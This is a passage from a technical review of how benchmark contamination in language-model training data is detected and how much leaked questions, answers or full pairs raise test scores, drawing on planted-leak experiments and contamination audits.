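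The weights are the same as decon's, but the second condition gives the answer much more influence. Suppose a document contains the tank question with changed numbers, followed by the original solution. The stem overlap is 0.61 and the answer overlap is 1, so sc = 0.46 + 0.25 = 0.71. This is below 0.8, but the answer overlap alone flags the pair. Such a document is worth catching because it contains the entire reference solution.

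### Responses that are never examined

Both programs use the question to find candidate matches, then use the response to confirm or weaken them. If the training data contain a response without its question, or with a thoroughly reworded question, neither program compares that response with the test item.

The five training documents in the tank example show the effect. The table below uses words in place of tokens, weights all five-word runs equally, and treats the item's full worked solution as the response.

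| Training document | Question overlap | Answer overlap | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Full copy | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| (b) Question only | 100% | 0% | 0.75 |
| (c) Solution only | 0% | 100% | Not scored (would be 0.25) |
| (d) Changed numbers | 61% | 0% | 0.46 |
| (e) Reworded question, original solution | 0% | 100% | Not scored (would be 0.25) |

A query-only rule such as a shared run of 13 words removes (a), (b) and (d). With a threshold of 0.8 or 0.85, the weighted score removes only (a). Adding the response thus changes the verdicts on (b) and (d) from "remove" to "keep". Neither rule removes (c) or (e), even though each contains the complete solution.

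Under the presence standard, the new verdict is correct for (d), since the document contains a different problem with a different answer, but wrong for (b), since the question is in the data word for word. Under the effect standard, whether the verdict on (b) is correct depends on whether training on a question without its answer raises a model's score.

Decon misses (c) and (e) for two reasons. Its index contains only questions, and these documents share no 5-gram with the question, so the program never retrieves them. Even if decon did examine them, a perfect answer match would contribute only 0.25 to the score. Under IronLLM's second condition, both documents would count as contaminated because aio = 1, but the program would still not retrieve them.

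OpenCompass, an open toolkit for evaluating models, uses labels instead of weights. It applies the web-search method of Li and colleagues to label each test item as clean, contaminated in the question, or contaminated in both question and answer. Users can then decide which labels to worry about, which they can't do when a single score combines the two parts. But these labels also don't cover an answer that appears without its question.

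*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine that can find any string in a whole corpus, including a response. The paper still favours questions for its contamination checks on 24 benchmarks, because a question is usually long enough to identify an item, while an answer may be only a number or one option. This is a strong argument for short answers, but it doesn't apply to worked solutions or programs.

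### One joined text

Joining the query and response before the search lets the response affect which documents are retrieved. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check whether one of its starting models, a version of Olmo 3, had already been fine-tuned on 800 science questions from the benchmark SuperGPQA. Those questions were used to steer the paper's training method, in which one model writes practice questions for another.

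They joined each question with its options and reference answer into a single string. They also joined the user's and assistant's messages in each of about 2.15 million fine-tuning records, leaving out system messages and tool output, which were mostly boilerplate and code. Then they compared the sets of 13-word runs in the test items and the records, using short signatures to estimate similarity. A pair counted as a match if its Jaccard similarity was at least 0.8, or if at least 80% of the record's runs occurred in the test item. They found no matches.

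In the tank example, every document scores above zero against the joined text. The Jaccard similarity, with 13-word runs and punctuation removed, is 100% for the full copy, 44% for the question alone, 21% for the solution alone, 14% for the changed numbers and 13% for the reworded question with the original solution. The solution now contributes to the search, but only the full copy reaches 0.8. Joining the texts also loses information, since the last two documents score almost the same although the first contains a different problem and the second contains the reference solution.

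The second measure, containment, works better for fragments. Every run in the bare question or the bare solution also occurs in the joined item, so both would score 100%. In practice, Chen and colleagues excluded records under 200 characters, and both of these documents are shorter than that.

Long replies are a bigger weakness. Suppose a test item's joined string is 100 words long and appears in full in a 1,000-word exchange. The record has 988 runs of 13 words, 88 of which come from the test item. Containment and Jaccard similarity are both about 9%, far below the threshold, although the record contains the whole item. The opposite measure, the share of the item's runs that occur in the record, would be 100%. Chen and colleagues used the share of the record's runs because they wanted to find short records copied from much longer textbook passages, and it is the right measure for that. Their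 result is therefore good evidence against short copies of the 800 questions, but weak evidence against copies inside long conversations.

Embeddings have a similar problem. If one vector represents both the query and the response, a long solution can dominate it, and different problems with similar solution steps may get similar vectors. Splitting the text into windows, as NVIDIA does with prompts, would help, but each window would represent only part of the item, so the query and response would again need separate scores.

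### Searching for the response

The most direct way to find a leaked response is to search for it separately. Researchers did this early on for code, where the reference solution is a program and usually long enough to recognise. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method by Riddell and colleagues (2024) that takes the higher of two similarity scores:

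score = max(edit similarity, Dolos similarity)

The edit similarity comes from the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dolos, a plagiarism detector for source code, can recognise a copied program even after someone has renamed its variables. Taking the maximum means that a high score on either measure is enough, whereas in a weighted sum a low score on the other would reduce the total. Using this method, Riddell and colleagues found that two Python benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, overlap with two public training corpora, The Pile and especially The Stack, a collection of source code.

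The survey also describes a check Microsoft researchers ran on the training exercises for their code model phi-1. They turned code snippets into vectors of length 1 and retrieved the nearest ones by Euclidean distance. This gives the same ranking as cosine similarity because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v) for such vectors. N-gram overlap failed on this data because it missed similar logic in differently written functions.

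The same maximum could combine query and response similarity as max(q, r). With a threshold of 0.8, (a), (b), (c) and (e) in the tank example would all count as contaminated, and only the changed-numbers problem would stay. Of the scoring rules considered here, only this one catches the two documents with a leaked solution and no recognisable question. It needs a second index, built from the responses, and a minimum response length to exclude answers such as "15".

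Adding responses to the index would take little compute, because NVIDIA builds the benchmark side of its pipeline once, including the n-gram and embedding indexes, and shares it between all its runs. Most of the extra compute would go to scanning the responses in the training data, which for reasoning models are many times longer than the prompts. Since models often word their solutions differently, a response search based on wording works best on data that people copied from the web.

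### A judge that reads both parts

A judge could consider the query and response together without giving each a fixed weight. It could recognise, for instance, that "concave f 20 cm" is not the answer to the lens question, or that two differently worded solutions reach the same result by the same steps. Current pipelines only partly use this ability. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, for example, never gives its judge the response.

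Yang and colleagues come closer to comparing responses in their check of SFT data. They retrieve instructions whose cosine similarity to a benchmark question exceeds 0.8, then pass the pairs to a language model and to human inspectors. A pair counts as contaminated only if both the meaning and the "evaluation target" match. This should avoid flagging similar problems that require something else. However, retrieval still depends on the instruction alone, so the check misses a leaked solution attached to an unrelated prompt. Reflection's check of competitive-programming solutions does examine the response.

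Including the reasoning in the replies shown to a judge would also require a different way of shortening them. A 5,000-token reasoning reply in English has roughly 20,000 characters, so NVIDIA's 8,000-character cap would keep the start of the reply and its final answer but cut more than half of the working.

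## Does a leaked question raise scores without its answer?

In most experiments, scores rise little or not at all when a test question leaks into pre-training text without its answer, but they can rise a lot when the answer leaks too. The main exception is reinforcement learning, where a model can improve on a test by training on its questions without the answers.

Researchers measure these effects by adding chosen parts of a test to one model's training data, training another model on clean data, and comparing the two models' scores.

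### Why the pair should matter

A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. If a document contains a query x followed by its response y, the training loss is

−log p(x) − log p(y | x)

During the test, the model receives x and must produce y, so its score depends on p(y | x). Only the paired leak, of the four kinds, trains p(y | x) directly. A query alone trains p(x), which makes the model better at predicting the wording of the question. A response alone trains p(y), the probability of the response without the question. An unpaired leak trains p(x) and p(y) but not the link between them.

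Researchers can measure a model's familiarity with a question without testing whether it knows the answer. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) gave seven open models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and checked whether they could write the rest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct closely matched the ending of 22.6% of the problems. For 11.4% of the problems, it did so while models from other families typically wrote something very different. This suggests that it had seen those questions in training, but doesn't show that it knew the answers.

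The separation is not strict, because the same parameters produce all these probabilities. Each token also depends on the response so far as well as on the question, so a model can predict much of a long response from its earlier tokens. A model that has memorised the solution to the tank problem may need to produce only the first few words, "The tank loses 6 litres", to continue to the right answer. If it has seen only "15" on a page by itself, it has no opening words to continue from. Leaked responses should therefore help most when the response is itself the content to be produced, as in translation, summarisation and programming.

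Some queries contain their response. An MMLU question includes the text of the correct option, and a reading-comprehension passage usually contains the answer.

### Early results with GPT-2

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* made this comparison in 2024 with GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model. The researchers trained it from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and added one copy of the test data, either the input text alone or the input text with the prompt and correct answer. They ran each version with three random seeds, and the table shows the means and standard deviations.

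| Test and metric | No leak | Text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of short texts (accuracy, %) | 48.34 ± 2.32 | 54.89 ± 0.80 | 51.02 ± 0.35 |
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 22.87 ± 0.09 | 23.03 ± 0.05 | 23.13 ± 0.09 |
| SQuAD (F1, word overlap with the correct answer) | 9.07 ± 0.19 | 9.78 ± 0.12 | 11.45 ± 0.58 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news summaries (ROUGE-L, overlap with the reference) | 16.44 ± 0.93 | 17.91 ± 0.27 | 19.49 ± 0.04 |

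Leaking the text alone produced about 30% of the full leak's gain on SQuAD and about 48% on the news summaries. In both tasks the input shares a lot of wording with the response, so a text-only leak is most likely to help there.

We can learn little from the other two rows. On MMLU, all three models scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing. On SST-2, the model with the text-only leak appears to score higher than the one with the full leak, but 55.8% of the examples are positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would have outscored all three. The differences may come from a changed preference for one label.

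On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores rose with the number of copies in the training data up to about ten, then declined, in some cases to below the clean model's score.

### Translation at two model sizes

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran a much larger experiment. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, after removing the roughly 10% of test examples that were already in the data. They then resumed training from a saved checkpoint with test sentences from WMT 2023, an annual translation competition. They gave some models only the source sentences, others only the reference translations (the targets), and others the full pairs in the format of the test.

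The next table shows the average change in BLEU over 13 language pairs when the leak came 90% of the way through training. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The clean models averaged 15.2 (1B) and 22.5 (8B).

| Model | Copies | Source only | Target only | Full pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
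| 1B | 10 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +3.4 |
| 1B | 100 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +5.2 |
| 8B | 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| 8B | 10 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| 8B | 100 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +14.6 |

Even 100 copies of the source sentences made almost no difference to scores, and the larger model benefited no more than the smaller one. The target sentences helped slightly more, with 100 copies raising the 8B model's score in 11 of the 13 language pairs. This fits the idea that a response can help when it is the text the model has to produce.

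A comparison with WMT 2024, which had not leaked, points to another explanation. For the five language pairs with published scores in both years, 100 copies of the targets raised the 8B model's score by 0.9 points on both the leaked texts and the new ones. The model had apparently become slightly better at translating, perhaps from training on more good text in the target languages. The full source-target pairs raised its score by 13.8 points on the leaked texts and 2.9 on the new ones, so most of that gain was specific to the leaked test.

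The timing of the leak affected how much full pairs raised scores. Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the data 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread it evenly between 30% and 90%. Spreading it out inflated the final scores most, while the effect of an early leak partly faded. Leaking only one side of a pair did not consistently raise scores under any schedule tested.

They also tested unpaired leaks by planting one copy of the source sentences and one copy of the target translations late in training, as separate texts. These leaks inflated scores more than the targets alone did, especially in the 8B model, but less than the full pairs. The effect was larger when a source and its target fell in the same training batch. A single copy of the targets had no measurable benefit on average, so even a small effect would exceed that. Still, the result suggests that a model can sometimes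 connect a sentence with its translation without seeing them together.

These results all come from one random seed and one ordering of the data. Kocyigit and colleagues warn that scores for individual language pairs fluctuated between checkpoints, so differences of a few tenths of a point in the averages mean little. The gap between full pairs and every other condition is far too large to be explained by such fluctuations.

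### Code

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, compared all four kinds of leak in code translation, generation and summarisation, using Java and Python.

One set of experiments used two small models, RoBERTa (125 million parameters) and GPT-2 (150 million), pre-trained from scratch with 20 passes over the data. The models were then fine-tuned for 50 epochs on up to 100,000 examples of each task, and every experiment was repeated five times. None of the leaks, including the paired one, produced a significant gain.

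The fine-tuning had hidden a large effect. When the researchers tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning, the paired leak raised its score for translating Java into C# from 10.00 to 41.48 on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to the reference program. They didn't repeat the other three leaks without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned results can't show that those three are harmless, because the same procedure failed to detect the effect of the paired leak.

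The other experiments used two larger models with public training data, LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion). Retraining these was impractical, so the team searched the models' training data for suitable code and comments and built sets of 100 test items per task. For the half-leaks, they wrote the missing half by hand. The comparison set contained the same items with variables and functions renamed.

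| Leak | Tasks tested | Score on leaked items relative to renamed items |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | Translation, summarisation | −3.95% to +3.41% |
| Response only | Translation, generation | −9.19% to +1.29% |
| Unpaired | Translation | −7.60% to +4.65% |
| Paired | Generation, summarisation | +5.62% to +21.82% |

Leaked questions raised scores significantly only when their answers leaked too. LLaMA scored 36.44 on ROUGE-L when summarising Java functions that had leaked without a summary, against 37.09 for the renamed versions. On functions that had leaked with a descriptive comment, it scored 45.32, against 39.56 for the renamed versions.

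The first three rows do not establish that these leaks have no effect. No task appears in both the unpaired and the paired row, because equivalent programs in two languages rarely share a file. Renaming might also make an item easier or harder, whatever the model has seen. The significance tests seem to have looked only for gains, although the paper describes them as two-sided. In one unpaired test, LLaMA's average was clearly lower on the leaked items (24.80) than on the renamed ones (26.54), with standard deviations below 0.1 over five runs, yet the reported p-value is 1.000. There was no sign in these experiments that half-leaks or unpaired leaks inflate scores, but the comparison is too rough to exclude an effect of a few percent. An effect of that size would be compatible with the translation experiment, where unpaired leaks gave a small benefit.

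CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L measure resemblance to the reference answer, so reciting a memorized answer directly raises the score. A test that ran the programs might show a smaller effect.

### Responses and partial items

The translation results suggest that leaked responses alone do little to raise scores, even when the model has to produce long text. Palavalli and colleagues found a similar result for summaries. They continued pre-training GPT-2 Large on test data mixed with 10,000 ordinary web texts, then fine-tuned it on separate training examples. They compared each contaminated model with a control that was trained on similar items from outside the test. In the table, "part" means the summary without its document for the first three tests, and the question and answer without the passage for the last two.

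| Test and metric | Neither | Part, test items | Part, similar items | Whole, test items | Whole, similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (ROUGE-L) | 19.80 | 18.16 | 18.02 | 20.08 | 19.99 |
| SAMSum (ROUGE-L) | 25.83 | 25.77 | 25.74 | 26.98 | 26.39 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (ROUGE-L) | 18.15 | 18.01 | 18.24 | 19.50 | 18.93 |
| SQuAD (exact match, %) | 41.76 | 38.77 | 44.62 | 53.38 | 52.44 |
| Children's Book Test (exact match, %) | 19.41 | 46.51 | 40.77 | 52.06 | 44.19 |

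Leaked summaries did not improve ROUGE-L on any of the three summarisation tests, and lowered it on XSum. Leaking whole items from all of SQuAD raised exact match by 11.6 points, but the control, which used similar questions that weren't in the test, raised it by 10.7. Over three runs, standard deviations were roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for ROUGE-L and about 1 point for exact match.

Compared with the controls, leaking questions with their answers lowered scores by about 6 points on SQuAD and raised them by about 6 on the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word in a story. Palavalli and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in format between the leaked text and the test could explain the weak results for partial items. That seems plausible for SQuAD, where the model was trained on questions without passages and then tested with them, but the control model had the same mismatch and still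 improved.

### Practising on the questions

Reinforcement learning gives a model another way to benefit from a bare question, because the model writes its own answers during training. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, deliberately trained models on test questions without the answers. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 answers.
2. The most common final answer becomes the provisional label.
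3. Answers that agree with this label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. The model trains on 32 of the answers with these rewards, and the process repeats.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Zuo and colleagues report that the method worked nearly as well as training on the same questions with the correct answers.

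This works even when the majority is sometimes wrong. Suppose most of the model's answers to the tank problem are scattered and the most common one is 16. An answer of 12 earns nothing, just as it would if it were graded against the true answer, 15. *ETTRL* (2025) calls this a "lucky hit". But the method also rewards 16 and punishes 15, so it depends on a model that is right often enough. *MS-TTRL* (2026) describes training quality as highly dependent on the reliability of these provisional labels, and cites several attempts to improve them.

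The model's starting ability seems to matter a lot. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), the same method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 21.3 points on MATH-500 but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 8.7 points on MATH-500 and nothing on SynLogic.

The leaked questions do not explain the whole gain. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, so much of what the model learned was general. Qwen is also poorly suited to this test. Anand cites earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word from their first 60%. If it had seen the solutions as well, reinforcement learning may have brought out answers it had already learned. But Zuo and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, so the effect is not confined to Qwen.

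### Is a leaked question contamination?

Palavalli and colleagues exclude questions leaked without their answers from their definition of contamination, but they still expect such leaks to raise scores, just as extra text from any field helps a model adapt to that field. They did not test this. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* does count such leaks as contamination and calls them "text contamination".

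For ordinary pre-training, the results favour Palavalli and colleagues on whether leaked questions alone raise scores in practice. Source sentences did not improve translation, leaked code without its summary or translation had no detectable effect, and the gains on SQuAD and news summaries were modest. Palavalli and colleagues expected some improvement from adaptation to the field, but even that mostly did not appear.

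Their definition fits other evidence less well. It includes leaked summaries, which did not help in their own experiments, and excludes training on unlabelled test questions, which raised a model's AIME score by 27 points. Zuo and colleagues did nothing improper, since they openly describe their method as training on the test. But if a developer did the same without disclosing it, readers would compare the result with the scores of models that had not trained on those questions. Dodge and colleagues' warning that leaked queries can make results misleading would fully apply, even though no answer had leaked.

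A definition of contamination based only on which text leaked can't determine whether a question raises scores without its answer, because the effect also depends on how training uses the text. It seems more useful to record which parts were present and in which phase of training, and to treat the effect on scores as a separate question.

### What a match is worth

By the effect standard, a paired match in pre-training data is much stronger evidence of an inflated score than a query match. Keeping a page that contains only the tank question is therefore probably right in pre-training. This supports thresholds such as the one in *K2-Horizon*, which can leave a question in the data if none of its answer is there. It is also a reason not to pool an item's matches across the whole corpus, since pooling can make an unpaired leak look like a pair.

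A query match is stronger evidence of contamination than knowing that only the question leaked, because the answer often appears near the question, as it did for most of the MMLU questions that Li and colleagues found on the web. A query-only check can't distinguish pages that include the answer from pages that don't, so it will flag some harmless pages along with the harmful ones.

The case for checking the query alone is stronger in SFT and RL data. An SFT prompt comes with a reply, and if that reply is correct, the record is a paired leak even when the reply shares no wording with the reference solution. An RL prompt usually comes with a reference answer or a checker, which is used to reward the model for correct responses. A lack of overlap between responses is therefore a bad reason to keep either record.

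A paired match does not guarantee a higher score either. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, planted the 5,000 test problems of MATH, with full solutions, in the pre-training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. With up to ten copies, accuracy stayed near that of the clean model, and it jumped at around 100. A single copy made the solutions much easier for most of the models to predict, so a model can get better at predicting a solution well before it can write it out without a mistake. Kocyigit and colleagues trained their 8B model on 100 copies of full pairs in Yoruba, a language they had otherwise left out of the training data, and its BLEU score went from 1.4 to 1.3.

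Results also vary between training runs. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on leaked items raised accuracy by 49 points in one experiment and lowered it by 18 in another. Most planted-leak studies have between one and five runs per setting, enough to establish that leaking questions with their answers has a large effect, but not to rule out a small effect from leaking questions alone.

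The largest model in these controlled pre-training experiments has 8 billion parameters. Including 100 copies of full pairs had almost three times as large an effect on it as on the 1-billion-parameter model. The effect of source sentences alone did not grow, but two model sizes are a weak basis for predictions about current models. The tasks are mostly translation, summarisation, code and reading comprehension. None of these experiments added competition problems without their answers to the pre-training data of a model that was later trained to reason at length, so nobody has measured whether such a model would benefit from having seen the question in pre-training.

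A harmless leak can also become a harmful one. If a developer has a strong model write new solutions to a set of prompts that happens to include a test question without its answer, and the model solves it, the next model will train on the question together with a correct answer.

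## What does each measure wrongly flag, and what does it miss?

A query-only check flags many texts that have little to do with the test, mainly when the test questions are short or resemble one another. Requiring a matching response removes most of these false positives, but it also misses real copies of test questions when the answer is left out or worded differently. Some verdicts are errors under only one of the two standards. For example, flagging a web page that has a test question without its answer is correct if contamination means that test material is present, but usually a false positive if it means that the material affects test scores.

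### The 1C audit

Chesnokov and Mingazov (2026), in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*, counted question matches and response matches separately. They trained a small model to find the right piece of code for a question in Russian about 1C:Enterprise, a business software platform with its own programming language. They also built a test of 3,413 questions, each with one correct piece of code. Of these, 2,883 come from forum discussions and 530 from fastcode, a catalogue of ready-made snippets.

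To build the training data, the researchers took public code from GitHub and had a language model write a question for each piece, which gave 784,057 examples. They then flagged a test item if its question or its code shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Texts shorter than 13 words had to match in full. The table shows how many of the 530 fastcode items different rules would flag.

| Rule | Items flagged | Share of fastcode |
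|---|---|---|
| Question matches | 46 | 8.68% |
| Code matches | 86 | 16.23% |
| Either matches | 121 | 22.83% |
| Both match | 11 | 2.08% |
| Question and code match exactly, as a pair | 0 | 0% |

The 22.83% consists of 14.15% where only the code matched, 6.60% where only the question matched and 2.08% where both did.

All 46 matching questions are generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array" or "Path to a file". A language model that writes short search phrases for code could easily produce the same titles without having seen the test. Forum questions are longer and describe a specific situation, and only one of the 2,883 matched. The 46 flags are correct if presence means only that the words are in the training data, but they are false positives if it means a copy of the test item, because none of the questions appeared with its own code.

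Chesnokov and Mingazov attribute the code matches largely to boilerplate, standard code that many programs share. This is plausible, since no fastcode snippet appeared in full in the training data. But people copy from snippet catalogues, so some of the 86 matches could be partial copies in GitHub projects. A single shared run of 13 words is not enough to tell a partial copy from boilerplate.

Even the 11 items with both matches are weak evidence of a leak. If question matches and code matches were unrelated, we would expect about 7.5 items to have both by chance (530 × 8.68% × 16.23%). An item's two matches may also come from different training examples.

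The model's ranking score, from 0 to 1, was 0.736 on the flagged fastcode items and 0.737 on the others. Judged by their effect on the score, most of the 121 flags therefore look like false positives.

### Short questions and stock phrases

Short texts cause the same problem in other kinds of matching. *Zyda* (2024), a report on a 1.3-trillion-token training set, examined 4.8 million pairs of documents that its software had matched as near-duplicates and found that wrong matches were more common among short documents. A few shared words make up a large part of a short text, so chance affects its score more.

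Exam-style questions are usually long enough to avoid this. *Infini-gram mini* flagged a test item if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred in the corpus. A language model then sorted the flagged items by what the matching documents contained:

| Content of the matching documents | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
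| Question, with the answer in another form | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

(The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%.)

If the standard is presence, only the flags in the last row are false positives, and they make up 1% to 3% of all flags. For example, the question "Where do you buy vegetables?" appeared in a dialogue unrelated to the test. If the standard is effect, questions that appear without answers are probably false positives too, at least in ordinary pre-training, which brings the total to between 12% and 33%. The choice of standard affects the false-positive total far more than accidental matches do.

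Developers can reduce accidental matches by using longer n-grams. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes a set of Armenian language models, one of which answered all 50 questions on a science test correctly. To check whether the test had leaked, the developers compared it with their science and mathematics training data. A rule that flags any shared 5-gram would have flagged 15 questions (30%), but no question shared an 8-gram with the data. No question had more than 5.9% of its 5-grams in the data, and the developers attributed the overlap to generic scientific phrasing.

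Stock phrases explain some of these matches. Anand counted 6,519 occurrences of "Express your answer as a common fraction" in the training corpus of OLMo 2, an earlier AllenAI model. The phrase has seven words, so it contains three 5-word runs but no 8-word run.

Longer n-grams do not help if the whole question is shorter than the n-gram. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorisation, had this problem because it planted test items in training data and needed an exact count of how often each one occurred. Test items are usually very short, and removing every document that contained one might have discarded too much data, so *Hubble* dropped the matching test items instead. This suits an experiment, but developers who did the same with a standard benchmark would no longer be reporting a score on the same test.

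### Shared passages

In reading-comprehension tests, the passage is part of the query and often comes from a public source. *Infini-gram mini* searched for the passages, not the questions. It classified 40.1% of SQuAD items as contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a filtered set of web pages. The rate was 2.7% in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% in another. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so the difference may depend on how much of Wikipedia each crawl contains.

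If contamination means that test text appears in the training data, these flags are correct, but only for the passages. If it means that the overlap affects scores, they have the same weakness as OpenAI's flags in the GPT-3 analysis, because a model can read the passage during the test anyway. Adding the response helps if the rule requires the answer to appear near the question, but not if the rule searches the passage for the answer, since most answers in such tests are phrases from the passage.

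### Changed numbers and names

A problem with changed numbers has a different answer but the same solution method. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search engine that finds such problems because it accepts similar words as well as identical ones. The researchers used it to search 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of them. The more flexible search flagged another 36, which the researchers checked by hand:

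- 18 were the same question with small changes.
- 11 were the same template with different numbers.
- 7 were unrelated.

The researchers report that 81% of the additional flags were correct when they count the templates as contamination. The share falls to 50% if only copies of the actual question count.

In one template, from the MATH benchmark, the test problem gives the sum of two numbers (25) and their difference (11), and asks for the larger number. The web text has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. The answers are 18 and 79, but both come from adding the two given numbers and halving the result. As with the changed tank problem, the flag could be correct by effect, and comparing the final answers would then wrongly clear the test problem.

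If two questions from the same template differ in a name instead of a number, they may have the same answer. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, found a test question about whether a certain crane could lift Mount Everest, and the training data contained the same question about Mount Emei in China. The answer to both is no, so comparing the answers would support flagging the test question even though it is not in the training data.

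### Narrow fields

While building a chat model for cybersecurity, Weerawardhena and colleagues compared public fine-tuning datasets with security tests and general ones. They found that embedding similarity between security texts is high by default. The texts share a specialised vocabulary, and the researchers suspect that embedding models have seen too little security text to make fine distinctions. For instance, the test question "How do you prevent SQL injection?" matched a request for a short article on input validation. The article was on the same topic but did not copy the test question.

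They raised the cosine threshold to 0.8 to reduce such false positives, then used a language-model judge to check the matches. The table gives the share of each test that the embeddings flagged and the share that the judge confirmed.

| Test | Training data | Flagged by embeddings | Confirmed by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecBench (security) | Tülu 2 | 32.61% | 0.0% |
| CyberMetric-500 (security) | Tülu 3 | 28.00% | 0.6% |
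| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Tülu 3 | 82.99% | 4.4% |
| HumanEval (Python) | Tülu 3 | 100.00% | 46.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Open-Platypus | 99.78% | 91.0% |

The problem also occurs with school mathematics problems, which resemble one another too. The judge rejected about 95% of the GSM8K items that the embeddings had flagged in Tülu 3. It confirmed most of the flags in Open-Platypus, whose developers openly included MATH problems.

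The judge's figures also contain errors. Exact matching found 97.8% of the MATH items in Open-Platypus, so the embeddings and judge together failed to confirm some word-for-word copies.

A threshold that works in one field may not work in another. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, two annotators labelled 180 claims as contaminated or uncontaminated. The researchers then tried cosine thresholds from 0 to 1, and agreement with the annotators was highest near 0.6. The better of two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, reached 82.2% accuracy, so it mislabelled almost one in five claims even with a threshold chosen on those same claims. NVIDIA uses this model with a threshold of 0.75, but only to select pairs for its judge, where a false positive does little harm.

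### What a query-only check misses

In the 1C audit, 75 items matched only in their code, so a query-only search would have missed them all. If contamination is defined by presence in the training data, any of these that are real copies are false negatives. If it is defined by effect on scores, the error is probably small in pre-training, where leaked responses alone did little to raise scores, but it could be more serious in SFT data.

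A reply can also contain a complete test item when the prompt does not. For example, if a user asks a model to write a physics quiz, the reply may include a test question and its answer. A query-only check misses this, which is a false negative if contamination is defined by the item's presence, and probably also if it is defined by the item's effect.

*MiST* (2026), which describes a set of cybersecurity models, avoids this by joining all the turns of a conversation and searching the result for test questions and reference answers. It removes a training example if even one n-gram matches. This rule should miss few copies, but it is prone to false positives, especially since the index also includes the instructions that come with some tests. An unrelated example could match on a standard instruction alone. *MiST* deliberately generates no multiple-choice prompts for its synthetic data, which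 makes such a match less likely.

Searching only replies for test answers fails in the opposite case, when the test question and answer appear in the prompt but not in the reply. Weerawardhena and colleagues found a prompt that gave a test question about when brewers add hops, along with its answer, as a worked example. The prompt then asked an unrelated question about the record for reciting pi, and the reply answered that question. A search of the prompt finds the leaked test question, but comparing the reply with the test answer would find no match.

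### How much is a matching answer worth?

A matching response is useful evidence only if it would be unlikely to match by chance. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of a leak after the match = odds before × P(match | leak) / P(match | coincidence)

Suppose a page whose question matches a test question is equally likely to come from the test or from a similar exercise. Suppose also that a page from the test always includes the correct answer.

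When the answer is one of four letters, every leaked page contains the correct letter, but a different multiple-choice exercise has the same correct letter a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.25 = 4, so a matching letter raises the odds of a leak from even to 4 to 1, and the probability from 50% to 80%. For a yes/no answer, the ratio is only 2.

Suppose two people independently solve the same task with a 20-line program, and each line has a 50% chance of matching. The chance that all 20 lines match is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A full match is therefore about a million times more likely with a leak than without one, which makes a leak almost certain.

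The second figure depends heavily on each line adding independent evidence. If 15 of the 20 lines are boilerplate that everybody writes the same way, only five lines add evidence, and the ratio drops to 2⁵ = 32, about the same as for two or three matching answer letters. Giving rare n-grams more weight, as decon does, partly corrects for boilerplate.

A matching answer letter can be even weaker evidence that the answer leaked than the calculation suggests. A page that prints four options labelled A to D contains the letter B whether or not B is correct. It also contains the full text of the correct option. A search for either would match every complete copy of the question, including those without an answer key. To show that the answer leaked along with the question, a check has to find it marked as the answer, for example after "Ans:".

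Small integers have a similar problem, because a number such as 15 often appears near a question for other reasons. If 30% of comparable passages contain it, a match multiplies the odds by only 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

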